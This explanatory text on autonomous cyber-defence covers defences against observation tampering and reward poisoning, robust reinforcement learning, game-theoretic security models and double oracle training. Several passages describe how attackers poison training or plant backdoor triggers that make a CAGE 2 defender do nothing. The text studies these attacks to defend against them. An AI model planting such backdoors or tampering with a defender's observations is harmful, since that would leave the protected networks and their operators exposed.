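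A second source of evidence would cost the defender much less. Suppose the defender can inspect a quiet host at a cost of 0.1, using a tool that always finds a compromise and that the attacker cannot influence. If it inspects every quiet host and restores only the compromised ones, the average cost is 0.28 without tampering and 0.30 if the attacker hides every alert. However, it is difficult to find a tool that the attacker cannot also deceive.

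Alerts can also go missing without tampering. *Adaptive Cyber-Defense for Evolving Attacker Capabilities using Reinforcement Learning and Behavior Trees* (2026) adds a stealthy exploit to CAGE 2 that the detector flags only 10% of the time. In the example, with a miss rate of 90%, a host with no alerts would have a 0.18 probability of being compromised, and restoring it would have a clearly lower expected loss than waiting.

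### Poisoning defenders on software-defined networks

Han, Rubinstein and colleagues (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Defence in Software-Defined Networking*, tested what happens when an attacker interferes with a network defender's training. In a software-defined network, a central program controls all the switches, so a defender can easily observe and reconfigure the whole network. The test network had 32 nodes and 48 links. The attacker started with three nodes and spread towards a critical server by a fixed rule. The defender saw which links were on and which nodes were compromised, except for the 10% that its detector missed. It could isolate and patch a node, reconnect one, move the critical server or do nothing.

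The study trained two kinds of defender. A double deep Q-network (DDQN) estimates each action's Q-value, the total future reward it expects from taking that action, and picks the action with the highest value. Asynchronous advantage actor-critic (A3C) learns the probability of choosing each action directly, while several copies explore in parallel. Without interference, both protected the server. DDQN kept 21 nodes safe and connected to it, and A3C kept 20.

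The attacker first flipped the sign of up to 5% of the rewards during training. The defender took longer to learn but still found the best actions. Falsifying the defender's observations did far more damage. At each training step, the attacker made one compromised node look clean and one clean node look compromised, choosing the nodes that would most discourage the defender from its best action. The average number of nodes saved fell to 3.3 for DDQN and 4.9 for A3C.

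That attacker had full access to the model and could falsify any node, which is unlikely in practice. When the researchers limited the attacker to two possible nodes for each kind of false reading, it still more than halved the number of nodes saved. Attackers without access to the defender's model practised on their own model and did only slightly worse, even when the two models used different algorithms. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, also reports that attacks transfer between algorithms, so keeping a model secret offers limited protection.

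To counter the attack, Han and colleagues raised positive rewards by 5% whenever the defender had chosen its action deliberately rather than at random. They reasoned that the attacker was trying to discourage good actions, so a small bonus would offset the effect. The bonus made DDQN much less vulnerable to the restricted attack, but they called this result preliminary, and the bonus did not work well on the larger network they tried next.

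*Adversarial Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability in Autonomous Computer Network Defence* (Han, Hubczenko and colleagues, 2019) used a network of 100 nodes, of which the attacker could see only about a third or a half. The attacker trained its own model on the visible part and used that model to choose up to two false readings of each kind per step. In the strongest version of the attack, the attacker compromised the critical server in almost every run.

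Their new countermeasure, the inversion defence, tries to undo the tampering before the defender learns from it:

1. Take a recorded observation and find the action the defender currently rates highest.
2. Go through every node and calculate how reversing its reading would change that action's rating.
3. Reverse the readings that would raise the rating most, up to an assumed number of false readings.
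4. Train on the corrected record, either alone or alongside the original.

With the defence, the attacker compromised the server in fewer runs, under 30% on average. The defence helped even when the defender assumed one or three false readings of each kind and the attacker used two. When there was no attack, it usually left the result unchanged, and at worst the DDQN defender saved one node fewer. However, searching every node slowed training significantly.

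The inversion defence uses the model's ratings to identify false readings, although the model learned those ratings from tampered data. Neither study tested an attacker that knew about the countermeasure and chose false readings to defeat it.

### Backdoors in a CAGE 2 defender

A poisoned defender may also work normally until the attacker wants it to fail. In a backdoor attack, the policy learns to take an action the attacker chose whenever a particular pattern, called a trigger, appears in its observation. Rathbun, Oprea and Amato (2024), in *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, tested this on several tasks, including a CAGE 2 defender trained with PPO. The trigger made the defender do nothing roughly 93% of the time when the attacker could poison 1% of the training steps, and roughly 31% of the time when the attacker could poison 0.5%.

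Two older backdoor attacks succeeded less than 6% of the time on the same defender. They depend on inserting extreme rewards, which the test did not allow because a simple range check would catch them. The newer attack keeps every reward within the normal range. It is also designed to preserve the defender's performance when the trigger is absent, so a good score in ordinary tests is little evidence that a defender has no backdoor.

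Filtering observations can remove some triggers. On an Atari game, one filter cut the attack's success rate to 18%, but an attacker who knew how the filter worked chose a trigger that survived it. Rathbun and colleagues recommend isolating training systems so that attackers cannot reach them. Isolation is easier for a defender that trains only in a closed simulator than for one that keeps learning on the network it protects.

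### Training for the worst permitted observation

Adversarial training prepares a classifier for the worst version of each input, and robust reinforcement learning applies the same idea to a sequence of decisions. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, set out the theory for attackers who change what a policy observes. In each true state s, the attacker shows the policy a false observation ν(s), chosen from a permitted set B(s). The aim is to find the policy π with the highest return against the worst such attacker:

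max over π, min over ν with ν(s) in B(s): expected value of Σ γᵗ rₜ, where each action aₜ is drawn from π(· | ν(sₜ))

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. The worst-case value of a fixed policy in state s is:

V(s) = min over ŝ in B(s): Σₐ π(a | ŝ) Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

The policy picks its action a from the false observation ŝ, but the probability p of reaching the next state s′ depends on the true state s. The term V(s′) is also a worst-case value, so the formula includes all the later damage a false observation can cause. Applying the formula repeatedly, from any starting guess, gives the policy's exact worst-case value.

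Finding the best policy is harder. Ordinary problems of this kind have a single policy that is best in every state, but Zhang and colleagues proved that there may be no such policy under tampering. In the hidden-alert example, for instance, the attacker can hide any alert, so the defender cannot tell whether a quiet host is compromised and should be restored, or is clean and should be left alone.

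They also proved an upper limit on the damage:

largest loss ≤ 2[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] × largest reward × D

D is the most that tampering can shift the policy's action probabilities, from 0 for no change to 1 for a complete change. The limit is very loose, because when γ = 0.99 and D is only 0.01, it allows a loss of about 198 times the largest reward, and no attack could cause a loss of more than 200 times that reward. However, the limit suggests a way to train the policy, which is to penalise it whenever a permitted change to its observation would change its action probabilities.

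The researchers tested this on simulated walking robots, using PPO. Each cell in the table gives the average reward without an attack, followed by the reward under the strongest of five attacks. The middle column shows policies that received attacked observations in half of their training steps.

| Robot | Ordinary PPO | PPO trained on attacked observations | PPO with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
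| Hopper | 3,168 → 734 | 174 → 42 | 3,523 → 1,403 |
| Walker2d | 4,620 → 914 | −11 → −12 | 4,912 → 2,468 |
| Humanoid | 5,271 → 884 | 234 → 98 | 6,624 → 6,074 |

Training directly on attacked observations ruined the policies' performance even without an attack. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the effects of attacks compound over a sequence of actions, so training against attacks that are too strong can make the task impossible to learn, while training against weak ones gives little robustness.

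The penalty worked much better and did not reduce ordinary performance in these tests, but it may do so for network defenders. A robot that slightly misreads a joint angle still needs to make almost the same movement, so its policy can ignore the error without losing much. In a network, changing one bit can make a compromised host look clean, and the two cases need different responses. A policy that treated them alike would be robust, but it would have to either ignore alerts or restore every host.

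Zhang and Chen (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, used reinforcement learning to train the attacker that chooses the false observations, and it did much more damage than earlier attacks. They then trained the policy and the attacker together, and found that a policy with memory could be more robust. Memory should also help a network defender, because a host that was compromised a moment ago is probably still compromised if nobody has restored it. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) concludes that the earlier robust methods were not robust enough against stronger attacks.

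All these methods prepare a policy only for the tampering that B(s) permits, and the designer has to guess this limit, called the tampering budget. For the robots, the budget was the most that any reading could change. For the 52 bits of a CAGE 2 observation, a designer might permit up to two flipped bits, which gives 1,378 false versions of each observation. An attacker who took over a server that collects alerts might be able to change many more bits.

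As of November 2026, the problem remains. *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) assumes that the agent knows the budget, or an upper limit on it, during learning, and does not cover larger changes. Guessing too low or too high can increase losses. In the hidden-alert example, a designer who expected the attacker to hide at most 40% of alerts would leave quiet hosts alone, and would lose 2.00 per host if the attacker hid them all. A designer who expected 50% would restore everything, and the loss would be five times as large as necessary whenever there was no tampering.

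### Recognising unfamiliar situations

A defender can also monitor whether its situation resembles those it met in training, which does not require a tampering budget. Samaddar, Potteiger and Koutsoukos built such a monitor for a CAGE 2 defender in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Neurosymbolic Autonomous Cyber Agents* (2024). They ran the trained defender for 10,000 episodes of 100 steps against each of two scripted attackers, B-line and Meander, and recorded what it observed after each action. The monitor uses these records to estimate how likely each new observation is, given the previous observation and the defender's action. It flags any observation whose estimated probability is at or below a threshold.

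With the threshold at zero, the monitor flags only changes that never occurred in training. In 1,000 new episodes against each attacker, it raised at least one flag in 1.5% of the Meander episodes and 0.1% of the B-line episodes. When the researchers raised the threshold to 0.00001, the monitor flagged every Meander episode and 78% of the B-line episodes, so they kept it at zero.

They then had the attacker switch from Meander to B-line partway through an episode. The monitor flagged the switch at the next step. The defender restored the affected host and then changed to a policy trained for B-line, and the situation became familiar again. When the researchers left out the restore, the defender changed policy but kept encountering unfamiliar states. In another test, they removed the B-line policy and its records. The monitor still flagged the switch, but it then raised many more flags because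 the defender had no suitable policy to change to.

The monitor can miss an attack that looks familiar. When an attacker hides an alert, a compromised host looks like the many clean hosts the defender saw in training. An attacker could also do something unusual but harmless to trigger unnecessary restores. Samaddar and colleagues propose handing unfamiliar situations to human experts, which would avoid some of those restores but slow the response.

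False alarms may also be much more common outside the simulator. The monitor is practical in CAGE 2 because only a small share of the possible states occurs, so 10,000 episodes cover most of the states that do. A real network would produce many harmless changes that the simulator never generated, and the designers could not make the monitor more lenient because its threshold is already zero.

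## Modelling attacker and defender as a game

A defender with accurate alerts can still lose to an attacker who has learned how it responds. Game theory helps designers find policies that remain effective when the attacker knows them. A game model specifies the players, their strategies, their payoffs and their information. A strategy is a complete plan, which may be one move in a simple game or a whole response policy in a complex one. A payoff is what a player gains or loses under a given combination of strategies, and a player's information is what it knows when it chooses.

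### Two servers and one monitor

Suppose a company would lose 10 if an attacker broke into server A and 4 if they broke into server B. The defender can watch only one server, and an attack on that server fails. The attacker picks one target without knowing which server the defender is watching. The game is zero-sum, meaning the attacker gains exactly what the defender loses.

| Defender's loss | Attack on A | Attack on B |
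|---|---|---|
| Watch A | 0 | 4 |
| Watch B | 10 | 0 |

Always watching the more valuable server seems sensible, but an attacker who notices will attack B every time, for a loss of 4. The defender can do better with a mixed strategy. If it watches A with probability p, its expected loss is 10(1 − p) from an attack on A and 4p from an attack on B. Raising p reduces one and increases the other, so the worst case is smallest when they are equal:

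10(1 − p) = 4p, so p = 5/7

The expected loss is then 20/7, or about 2.86, whichever server the attacker chooses. The probabilities matter, because tossing a fair coin would raise the worst-case expected loss to 5, which is worse than always watching A.

The attacker can do a similar calculation. If it attacks A with probability 2/7 and B with probability 5/7, the defender loses 20/7 on average whichever server it watches. Neither side can then gain by switching, so the two mixtures form a Nash equilibrium. The attacker mostly attacks the less valuable server because the defender mostly watches the more valuable one.

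A policy's exploitability here is how much more it loses to the attacker's best response than the equilibrium policy would. It is 4 − 2.86, or about 1.14, for always watching A, and 2.14 for the coin toss. *Learning Adaptive Defense Strategies* (Sayed, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) uses the same measure to score decoy placement. In larger games, a computer can find the equilibrium with a linear program, a standard type of optimisation. It finds the probabilities that make v as small as possible while keeping the expected loss from every attack at or below v.

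### When the attacker can observe the defender

In the two-server game, each side chooses without seeing the other's choice. An attacker who studies a network for months may learn the defender's probabilities before attacking. The game is then a Stackelberg game with the defender as leader, as in Brückner and Scheffer's model of spam filtering.

Commitment makes no difference in the two-server game. The defender could publish the 5/7 probability and still lose only 2.86 on average. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2014) notes that Stackelberg and Nash equilibria give the same answer in every finite two-player zero-sum game. As with randomly chosen detectors, the benefit of randomising disappears if the attacker can see the outcome of each draw. The 5/7 policy would then lose 5.71 on average, and always watching A would be better.

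Many security models, like the spam-filter games, use general-sum payoffs, in which each side assigns its own values to the outcomes. Suppose a thief could sell the data on A for 5 and the data on B for 10, while the defender would still lose 10 from a theft on A and 4 from one on B. The thief expects 5(1 − p) from attacking A and 10p from attacking B, and so prefers B whenever p is above 1/3. If the defender watches A just over a third of the time and B the rest, the thief will still attack B, and the defender's expected loss falls to about 1.33.

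If both sides chose at the same time, the defender's equilibrium probability would also be 1/3, but the thief would attack A 2/7 of the time and the expected loss would be 2.86. Commitment helps the defender here because it steers the thief towards B.

Korzhyk and colleagues prove that a defender's Stackelberg strategy is also a Nash strategy in a broad class of general-sum security games. The result assumes that the attacker can attack only one target, and that any guard or sensor able to cover a group of targets can also cover any subset of that group. A defender in such a game can therefore safely use the Stackelberg strategy without knowing whether the attacker is watching.

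The two can differ when the second condition fails. In one of the paper's examples, a single patrol must cover either targets 1 and 2 together or targets 3 and 4 together. The attacker is interested only in the first pair, and the defender would much prefer an attack on target 1. Under Stackelberg play, the defender patrols each pair half the time, which leaves target 1 just attractive enough for the attacker to choose it, and the defender's payoff is 9.5. If the attacker cannot observe the patrols, leaving the first pair exposed does not influence its choice. The defender therefore always covers that pair, the attacker chooses target 2, and the defender's payoff falls to −2. A network sensor that covers a whole subnet could create the same problem.

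The strategies can also differ when the attacker hits several targets at once, as network attackers often do. In Korzhyk and colleagues' experiments, differences were extremely rare with a single attack but relatively common with several.

### Uncertainty about the attacker's type

When a defender doesn't know which kind of attacker it faces, a Bayesian game can model the uncertainty by giving each possible type a probability. In the two-server game, the attacker might be the thief or a saboteur whose gains match the defender's losses. If the defender watched A just over a third of the time, it would lose 1.33 to the thief but 6.67 to the saboteur, who would attack A. If it watched A 5/7 of the time, it would lose 2.86 to either.

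The lower probability reduces the expected loss only if the defender is more than 5/7 (about 71%) sure of facing the thief. At 90%, the expected loss would fall from 2.86 to 1.87.

### Intrusions as games with hidden information

The two-server game lasts one move, while an intrusion lasts many and neither side sees the whole network. A partially observable stochastic game can represent this. Lanier and Vorobeychik (2026), in *A Scalable Approach to Solving Simulation-Based Network Security Games*, define one for an enterprise network by listing its parts, which in slightly simplified notation are:

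(S, A_att, A_def, P, r, O_att, O_def, Z_att, Z_def, γ)

The table explains each part and gives an example from *Compact Representation of Value Function in Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (Horák, Bošanský and colleagues, 2019). In the paper's game, an attacker moves through a network towards a target machine while the defender repositions one honeypot, a monitored decoy.

| Part | On an enterprise network | In the honeypot game |
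|---|---|---|
| S: states | Every machine's configuration, weaknesses and compromises | The set of machines the attacker holds |
| A_att: attacker's actions | An exploit and the machine to use it on | A route to the target |
| A_def: defender's actions | A countermeasure and the machine to use it on | The link that gets the honeypot |
| P: transitions | The probability of each next state, given both moves | The attacker takes each machine on its route until it meets the honeypot |
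| r: reward | The attacker's gain, which is the defender's loss | The attacker tries to keep its travel costs low, and the defender tries to raise them |
| O_att, O_def: observations | The alerts, scan results and other signals each side might receive | The defender learns only whether the honeypot caught anything, while the attacker sees the full state |
| Z_att, Z_def: observation probabilities | How likely each signal is, given what happened | The honeypot always detects an attacker who crosses it |
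| γ: discount | How much later rewards count | 1, so later costs count in full |

An equilibrium of such a game is a pair of probability distributions, one over the attacker's whole policies and one over the defender's. The CAGE challenges have most of the same components, but their attackers are scripted.

Hidden information makes these games very hard to solve. Each player has to estimate the state, the opponent's beliefs about the state, the opponent's beliefs about the player's own beliefs, and so on. Horák and colleagues avoid this by assuming that the attacker sees everything except the defender's current move. This is cautious, since a real attacker would usually know less.

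In Horák and colleagues' game, a network of n machines has 2^(n−2) + 1 states, which is 257 for ten machines and about 281 trillion for fifty. They therefore track one probability of compromise for each machine and ignore how the compromises are related. In their tests, this reduced solution quality by less than 1% and allowed much larger networks. Other researchers use approximate methods such as double oracle, which starts with a few policies and adds best responses.

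### Moving target defence

Moving target defence keeps changing a system's configuration so that what an attacker has learned about it may no longer apply. The defender must choose the next configuration, and a predictable rotation would give the attacker time to prepare. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Bayesian Stackelberg Markov Games* (Sengupta and Kambhampati, 2020) combines three features described earlier: the defender commits first, the attacker's type is uncertain, and each move affects the next state.

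The main example is a web application that can run on Python or PHP with either of two databases, giving four configurations, which are the states of the game. In each state, the defender either keeps the current configuration or switches to another. Switching between very different configurations carries a larger penalty. There are three types of attacker: a database specialist with 269 possible attacks, a mainstream hacker with 48 and an unskilled "script kiddie" with 34. The attacks come from a public database of vulnerabilities.

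The defender learns its switching probabilities in a simulator:

1. Start in one of the configurations and draw an attacker type at random, using the assumed probabilities.
2. Choose the next configuration from the current mixed strategy. The simulated attacker knows this strategy, but not the outcome of the draw, and usually chooses its best response. Both sides occasionally explore other moves.
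3. Calculate the damage if the attack works on the new configuration, and add the switching cost.
4. Update the estimated long-term value of that pair of moves for each side.
5. Use the new estimates to solve a small Bayesian Stackelberg game for the current configuration. The solution becomes the defender's new mixed strategy there.
6. Move to the new configuration and repeat.

The update in step 4 is:

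Q(s, d, a) ← (1 − α)Q(s, d, a) + α[r + γV(s′)]

Here s is the current configuration, d and a are the defender's and attacker's moves, r is the immediate reward and V(s′) is the estimated value of the next configuration. The learning rate α sets how far each result shifts the estimate, and γ was 0.8. Step 5 includes all three attacker types, even though only one has just acted, because a change in the defender's strategy may lead the others to switch attacks.

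Sengupta and Kambhampati prove that this process converges to a Stackelberg equilibrium. In the simulator, the learned strategy beat uniform random switching from all four configurations. It also beat an earlier game-theoretic strategy that ignored the current configuration and switched between only two of them. Another learning method, which did not account for an adaptive attacker, sometimes did worse than random switching. Whenever it began to favour a promising configuration, the attacker changed its attack to suit.

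These tests used the rational attacker that the model assumes. Sengupta and Kambhampati argue that experts cannot realistically supply all the payoffs in advance, so their method learns them by interacting with a simulator. But someone still has to estimate the payoffs to build the simulator, which bases damage on public severity scores and bases switching costs on how much the configurations differ.

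Some evidence from running software suggests that frequent changes disrupt attacks. Farhad, Tahera and colleagues (2026), in *MTD-Playground*, built a small emulated company network and changed its traffic routes at fixed intervals. With the shortest intervals, three kinds of multi-stage attack succeeded only 4–20% of the time. The attacker knew that the network used changing defences but not when the changes happened, so it was less informed than a Stackelberg attacker. The schedule also did not come from solving a game.

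### Deception with decoys

A defender who can maintain only a few decoys, or honeypots, must decide where to put them, and an attacker who learns the layout will go round them. Sayed and colleagues model this choice on an attack graph, a map of how an attacker can move between machines. The defender places honeypots on the links, and the attacker picks a path from an entry point to a target. For each machine on the path, the defender gains the machine's value if the link into it has a honeypot and loses that value otherwise. The full formula also weights captures and escapes and includes the costs of placing honeypots and of attacking.

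Suppose an attacker can reach a database worth 100 through either a web server worth 30 or a laptop worth 10, and the defender has one honeypot. With equal weights and the other costs left out, the solution takes five steps:

1. List the attacker's paths. There are two, one through each machine.
2. List the possible placements. There are four links, but a honeypot on a link into the database is always at least as good as one earlier on the same path, so only two matter.
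3. Calculate the defender's payoff for each placement and path, as in the table below.
4. Find the mixture with the best worst case. The honeypot should be between the web server and the database 55% of the time and between the laptop and the database 45% of the time.
5. Draw a placement at random with those probabilities.

| Defender's payoff | Path through web server | Path through laptop |
|---|---|---|
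| Honeypot between web server and database | −30 + 100 = 70 | −10 − 100 = −110 |
| Honeypot between laptop and database | −30 − 100 = −130 | −10 + 100 = 90 |

The mixture has an expected payoff of −20 against either path. A honeypot that always stayed between the web server and the database would have a payoff of −110 once the attacker noticed, so its exploitability would be 90.

The defender has to repeat the calculation whenever machines join or leave the network, and the number of paths and placements grows very quickly with the network's size. Sayed and colleagues trained language models on solved games with 8 to 25 machines to predict the new mixture directly. This reduced exploitability for all six models they tried. Without the training, no model, including four proprietary ones, did as well as giving every placement an equal chance.

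The results also depend on what the designer assumes about the attacker. In *Catch Me if You Can* (2023), the attack ends when the attacker touches a honeypot. The paper separately considers a "competent" attacker who can detect every honeypot. In Horák and colleagues' game, the attacker can change its route after encountering a honeypot. *A Game-Theoretic Taxonomy and Survey of Defensive Deception for Cybersecurity and Privacy* (2017) describes a game in which the defender also chooses how valuable each decoy appears. In an extension it describes, the attacker can probe machines before attacking but may get false answers.

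Deception may be a reason to leave a detected attacker in place. *Game theoretical modelling of network/cybersecurity* (2019), a review, reports an earlier argument by Horák's team that immediate eviction is not the best response. An evicted attacker can return undetected, knowing more about the defender's detection methods, so it may be better to let the attacker stay for a while and feed it worthless data. The CAGE 2 reward penalises every step of delay, so it would discourage a defender from learning this tactic.

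### Guessed payoffs

Many security games use payoffs that nobody has checked against real losses. *From Reconnaissance to Response* (2026) criticises this and proposes setting payoffs from vulnerability scores and simulations of financial loss. Those inputs are also estimates, so designers need to know how much an error in them would matter.

Sensitivity analysis varies an uncertain number and recalculates the result. Suppose the company in the two-server game is unsure how much it would lose from an attack on B. The table shows the worst-case loss for the original policy and for a more cautious one that assumes B is worth 8.

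| True value of B | Best achievable | Watch A 5/7 of the time | Watch A 5/9 of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.67 | 2.86 | 4.44 |
| 4 | 2.86 | 2.86 | 4.44 |
| 6 | 3.75 | 4.29 | 4.44 |
| 8 | 4.44 | 5.71 | 4.44 |

The cautious policy is a simple example of robust modelling, which means planning for the worst value in a range. It limits the loss to 4.44 across that range, but does worse than the original policy unless B's value is near the top.

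In a more realistic game, an uncertain payoff can change how much the defender does. *CyGym* (Lanier and Vorobeychik, 2025) simulates a network in which security measures interrupt useful work. The defender scanned less often as the value of that work rose from 0.1 to 10, and it stopped defending altogether when the cost of defensive actions was high enough. An organisation that misjudged either number could end up with a policy that doesn't suit its needs.

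### Attackers who do not behave as expected

*Using Deception in Markov Game to Understand Adversarial Behaviors* (2022) argues that real attackers do not typically choose the action with the highest return, and shows that the defender's payoff can change when attackers behave unexpectedly. This is a serious problem for general-sum strategies that depend on the attacker's preferences. In the earlier example, the defender watches A only a third of the time because it expects the thief to attack B. If the thief attacks A anyway, either by mistake or because the defender misjudged what A's data would sell for, the expected loss is 6.67.

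The defender's zero-sum equilibrium strategy limits its expected loss to 2.86 however the attacker chooses between A and B, even if the attacker is irrational. The limit also holds whatever the attacker's aims, because the calculation uses only the defender's losses. In exchange for this guarantee, the defender gives up the chance of reducing its loss to 1.33.

Bayesian models offer a compromise by including several kinds of attacker, but the designer has to choose the types and their probabilities. They are also hard to solve, and Korzhyk and colleagues note that the known exact methods work only for small security games. Korzhyk and colleagues also mention models of attackers who respond imperfectly, which make a defence less sensitive to errors in the estimated payoffs.

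### Attacks missing from the game

A guarantee covers only the moves in the model. Suppose the attacker can also reach server C, worth 6, which the designer left out. The defender never watches C, so it loses 6 whenever the attacker targets it, more than twice the calculated limit. If the designer had included C, the best mixture would have limited the expected loss to 3.87. Network defenders face this problem with zero-day exploits, which use weaknesses the defender does not know about.

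Lanier and Vorobeychik's CyGym treats a zero-day as hidden information. Both sides know the range of possible exploits and how likely each is, but only the attacker knows which extra exploit it has. Once the attacker uses it, the defender adds it to the list of known attacks. In their tests, the defender did better when it knew the extra exploit in advance, especially when there were few possible exploits.

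This lets a defender prepare for an exploit it cannot identify, as long as the exploit falls within the assumed range. The equilibrium offers no protection against kinds of action that the model does not represent, such as tampering with the alerts.

### Caution against weak attackers

A policy designed for the best attacker can do poorly against an ordinary one. If an unskilled intruder has only one exploit, which works on B, the equilibrium policy still loses 2.86 on average, while always watching B would lose nothing. If the attacker picks its target by tossing a coin, the equilibrium policy again loses 2.86 on average, while always watching A would lose 2.

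The same thing happened to the attacker in CyGym. Against a defender that scanned every seven days and reset the network every thirty, the approximate equilibrium attacker scored 840, while a random attacker scored about 1,044. The equilibrium strategy was designed for a capable defender rather than one that followed a fixed timetable.

A defender can shift its policy partway towards one that suits the attacker it expects. Watching A 60% of the time instead of 5/7 of the time would reduce the loss to the unskilled intruder from 2.86 to 2.4 but raise the worst-case loss to 4. The change is easier to justify if the defender can work out the attacker's type during the intrusion, although a skilled attacker may pretend to be unskilled at first.

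## Computing a defence by repeated best responses

A linear program can solve the two-server game because each side has only two strategies. A network game has too many possible response policies to list. Even a CAGE 2 defender that ignored its observations and fixed its moves in advance would have 145^100 possible plans for 100 steps, or about 10^216. But most of these plans are useless, and an equilibrium may need only a few good policies on each side. The double oracle algorithm searches for these policies by starting with a small pool for each side and adding a new one only when it would improve that side's result.

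### Double oracle on the two-server game

Bighashdel, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Space Response Oracles*, a survey of this family of methods, trace double oracle to research on robust planning in 2003. An oracle here is a procedure that finds a best response to the opponent's current mixture, and each side has one. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Choose one or more starting policies for each side.
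2. Work out the payoff for every pair of policies in the two pools, and solve this restricted game for its equilibrium.
3. For each side, search all possible policies, including those outside the pool, for a best response to the opponent's equilibrium mixture.
4. If a best response does better than that side's current mixture, add it to the pool.
5. Return to step 2, or stop if neither side can improve.

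The table follows the two-server game from a start where the defender can only watch A and the attacker can only attack A.

| Round | Defender's pool | Attacker's pool | Equilibrium of the restricted game | Defender's loss | Policy added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Watch A | Attack A | Watch A, attack A | 0 | Attack B, which raises the loss to 4 |
| 2 | Watch A | Attack A, attack B | Watch A, attack B | 4 | Watch B, which cuts the loss to 0 |
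| 3 | Watch A, watch B | Attack A, attack B | Watch A 5/7 of the time, attack A 2/7 of the time | 2.86 | None |

The third round gives the same equilibrium as the linear program. The algorithm saved no work here because it ended up with every strategy in the game. It would save a lot of work if the company had a hundred more servers worth 1 each. Attacking one of those would gain the attacker only 1, less than the 2.86 it already expects, so the defender would have no reason to watch them. The algorithm would still stop after three rounds, with two strategies on each side instead of 102.

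The pools matter because they preserve old strategies. If each side trained only against the opponent's latest strategy, the attacker would respond to "watch A" by attacking B, the defender would switch to watching B, the attacker would return to A, and so on without end. Bighashdel and colleagues describe how co-evolution researchers met the same problem and built archives of earlier strategies to solve it.

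In a finite game, double oracle always reaches a Nash equilibrium if the best responses and payoffs are exact. Every round before the last adds at least one new strategy, so the algorithm must eventually stop. By then, both oracles have searched every strategy without finding an improvement, so neither side can gain by switching. However, Bighashdel and colleagues cite a proof that in partially observable stochastic games, which are used to model intrusions, the number of rounds can grow exponentially under certain assumptions about how the algorithm breaks ties.

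Stopping early is risky because the result does not improve steadily. Bighashdel and colleagues measure exploitability in two-player zero-sum games as the sum of what each side could gain by switching. In the example, this sum is 4 in round 1, when the attacker could gain by switching to B, and still 4 in round 2, when the defender could gain by switching to B. It drops to 0 only in round 3. In the worst case, exploitability rises until the last round, so a designer who runs out of time may have a worse defence than an earlier round produced. Some variants instead select from the pool the mixture that is least exploitable in the full game, but this is hard to calculate in general.

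### Training the best responses

A realistic network allows too many policies for an oracle to search them all. Policy-space response oracles (PSRO), a framework Lanctot and colleagues introduced in 2017, can train policies with reinforcement learning instead. To train a new defender, the designer fixes the attacker's mixture and draws an attacker from it for each episode. The attackers do not learn while the defender trains, so the defender faces a stable problem that an ordinary algorithm such as PPO can handle. The designer then trains a new attacker against the defender's mixture in the same way.

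PSRO also estimates payoffs by running each pair of policies through a simulator, and it allows the new policy to train against a mixture other than the equilibrium. Using another mixture can help because the equilibrium of a small pool may be a poor guide to the full game. In round 2 of the example, the attacker's equilibrium strategy is always to attack B, so a defender trained against it would learn nothing about protecting A. One remedy is to give every policy in the opponent's pool at least a small probability, so that each new policy trains against a wider range of opponents.

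Training is an approximate search, so the exact guarantee no longer holds. If a new attacker fails to beat the current defence, the defence may be strong, or the attacker's training may have been too short or settled on a poor policy. Bighashdel and colleagues give a weaker guarantee that, in finite games, PSRO will still converge after enough rounds if its training always has some chance of finding an improvement when one exists. A designer with a limited budget cannot know how many rounds would be enough.

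A trained best response gives a lower bound on exploitability. If it gains 3 points, a perfect best response would gain at least 3. If no trained policy gains anything, Oliehoek and colleagues call the result a resource-bounded Nash equilibrium, which they interpret as "with these resources, we did not refute that this is an NE".

*Adversarial Deep Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Moving Target Defense* (Eghtesad, Vorobeychik and Laszka, 2019) is an early application of this approach to cyber defence. In its game, an attacker tries to take over ten servers by probing them one at a time. Each probe of a server raises the next probe's chance of taking it over, from about 5% on the first to 39% on the tenth. The defender can reinstall a server, which wipes out the attacker's progress but takes the server offline for seven time steps.

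The defender cannot see who controls each server. A server that has received few probes may be safe, or the attacker may have taken it quickly and moved on. Eghtesad and colleagues therefore gave the defender a simple form of memory by adding the time since each server's last probe and last reinstallation to the defender's observations.

Eghtesad and colleagues started both pools with hand-written rules and trained the best responses by deep Q-learning, which estimates the future reward from each action. The payoffs settled after about four training runs per side, each lasting about an hour and a half. The game is general-sum, so it could have several equilibria with very different payoffs, and the starting pools could determine which one the algorithm found. But the defender's final payoff was between 87 and 91 whether the pools started with hand-written rules or with policies that did nothing,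 which suggests that the result does not depend much on the starting point. However, every run used the same training method, so they could all have missed the same attack.

### Faster training and a mixture of defenders

Double oracle is slow with trained policies because both sides need new best responses in every round. Palmer, Swaby and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis of Autonomous Cyber-Defence Agents*, reuse what earlier policies have learned. They start new policies from previously trained models instead of from scratch. They also use potential-based reward shaping, which adds a guiding reward at each training step:

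extra reward = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s is the situation before the action, s′ is the situation after it, and γ is the discount on later rewards. The potential, Φ, estimates how good a situation is. For Φ, Palmer and colleagues use an earlier best response's value function, which estimates the total reward still to come under that policy.

Suppose an earlier CAGE 2 defender expected to lose another 30 points when an attacker had root on an enterprise server, but only 5 once the server was clean. If a new defender restores the server, it immediately loses 1 point but, with γ = 0.99, also receives an extra reward of 0.99 × (−5) − (−30) = 25.05. It therefore learns straight away that restoring was a good move, whereas without shaping it would have to learn this from the losses it avoided later.

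The extra rewards do not change which policy is best. Each step subtracts the potential that the previous step added, so over a whole episode only the potentials at the start and the end remain. The designer sets the potential at the end to zero, and no policy can affect the starting situation, so the extra rewards add up to the same total for every policy. They can still slow training if the earlier estimates are wrong, which could happen if the earlier policy learned them against a very different mixture of opponents.

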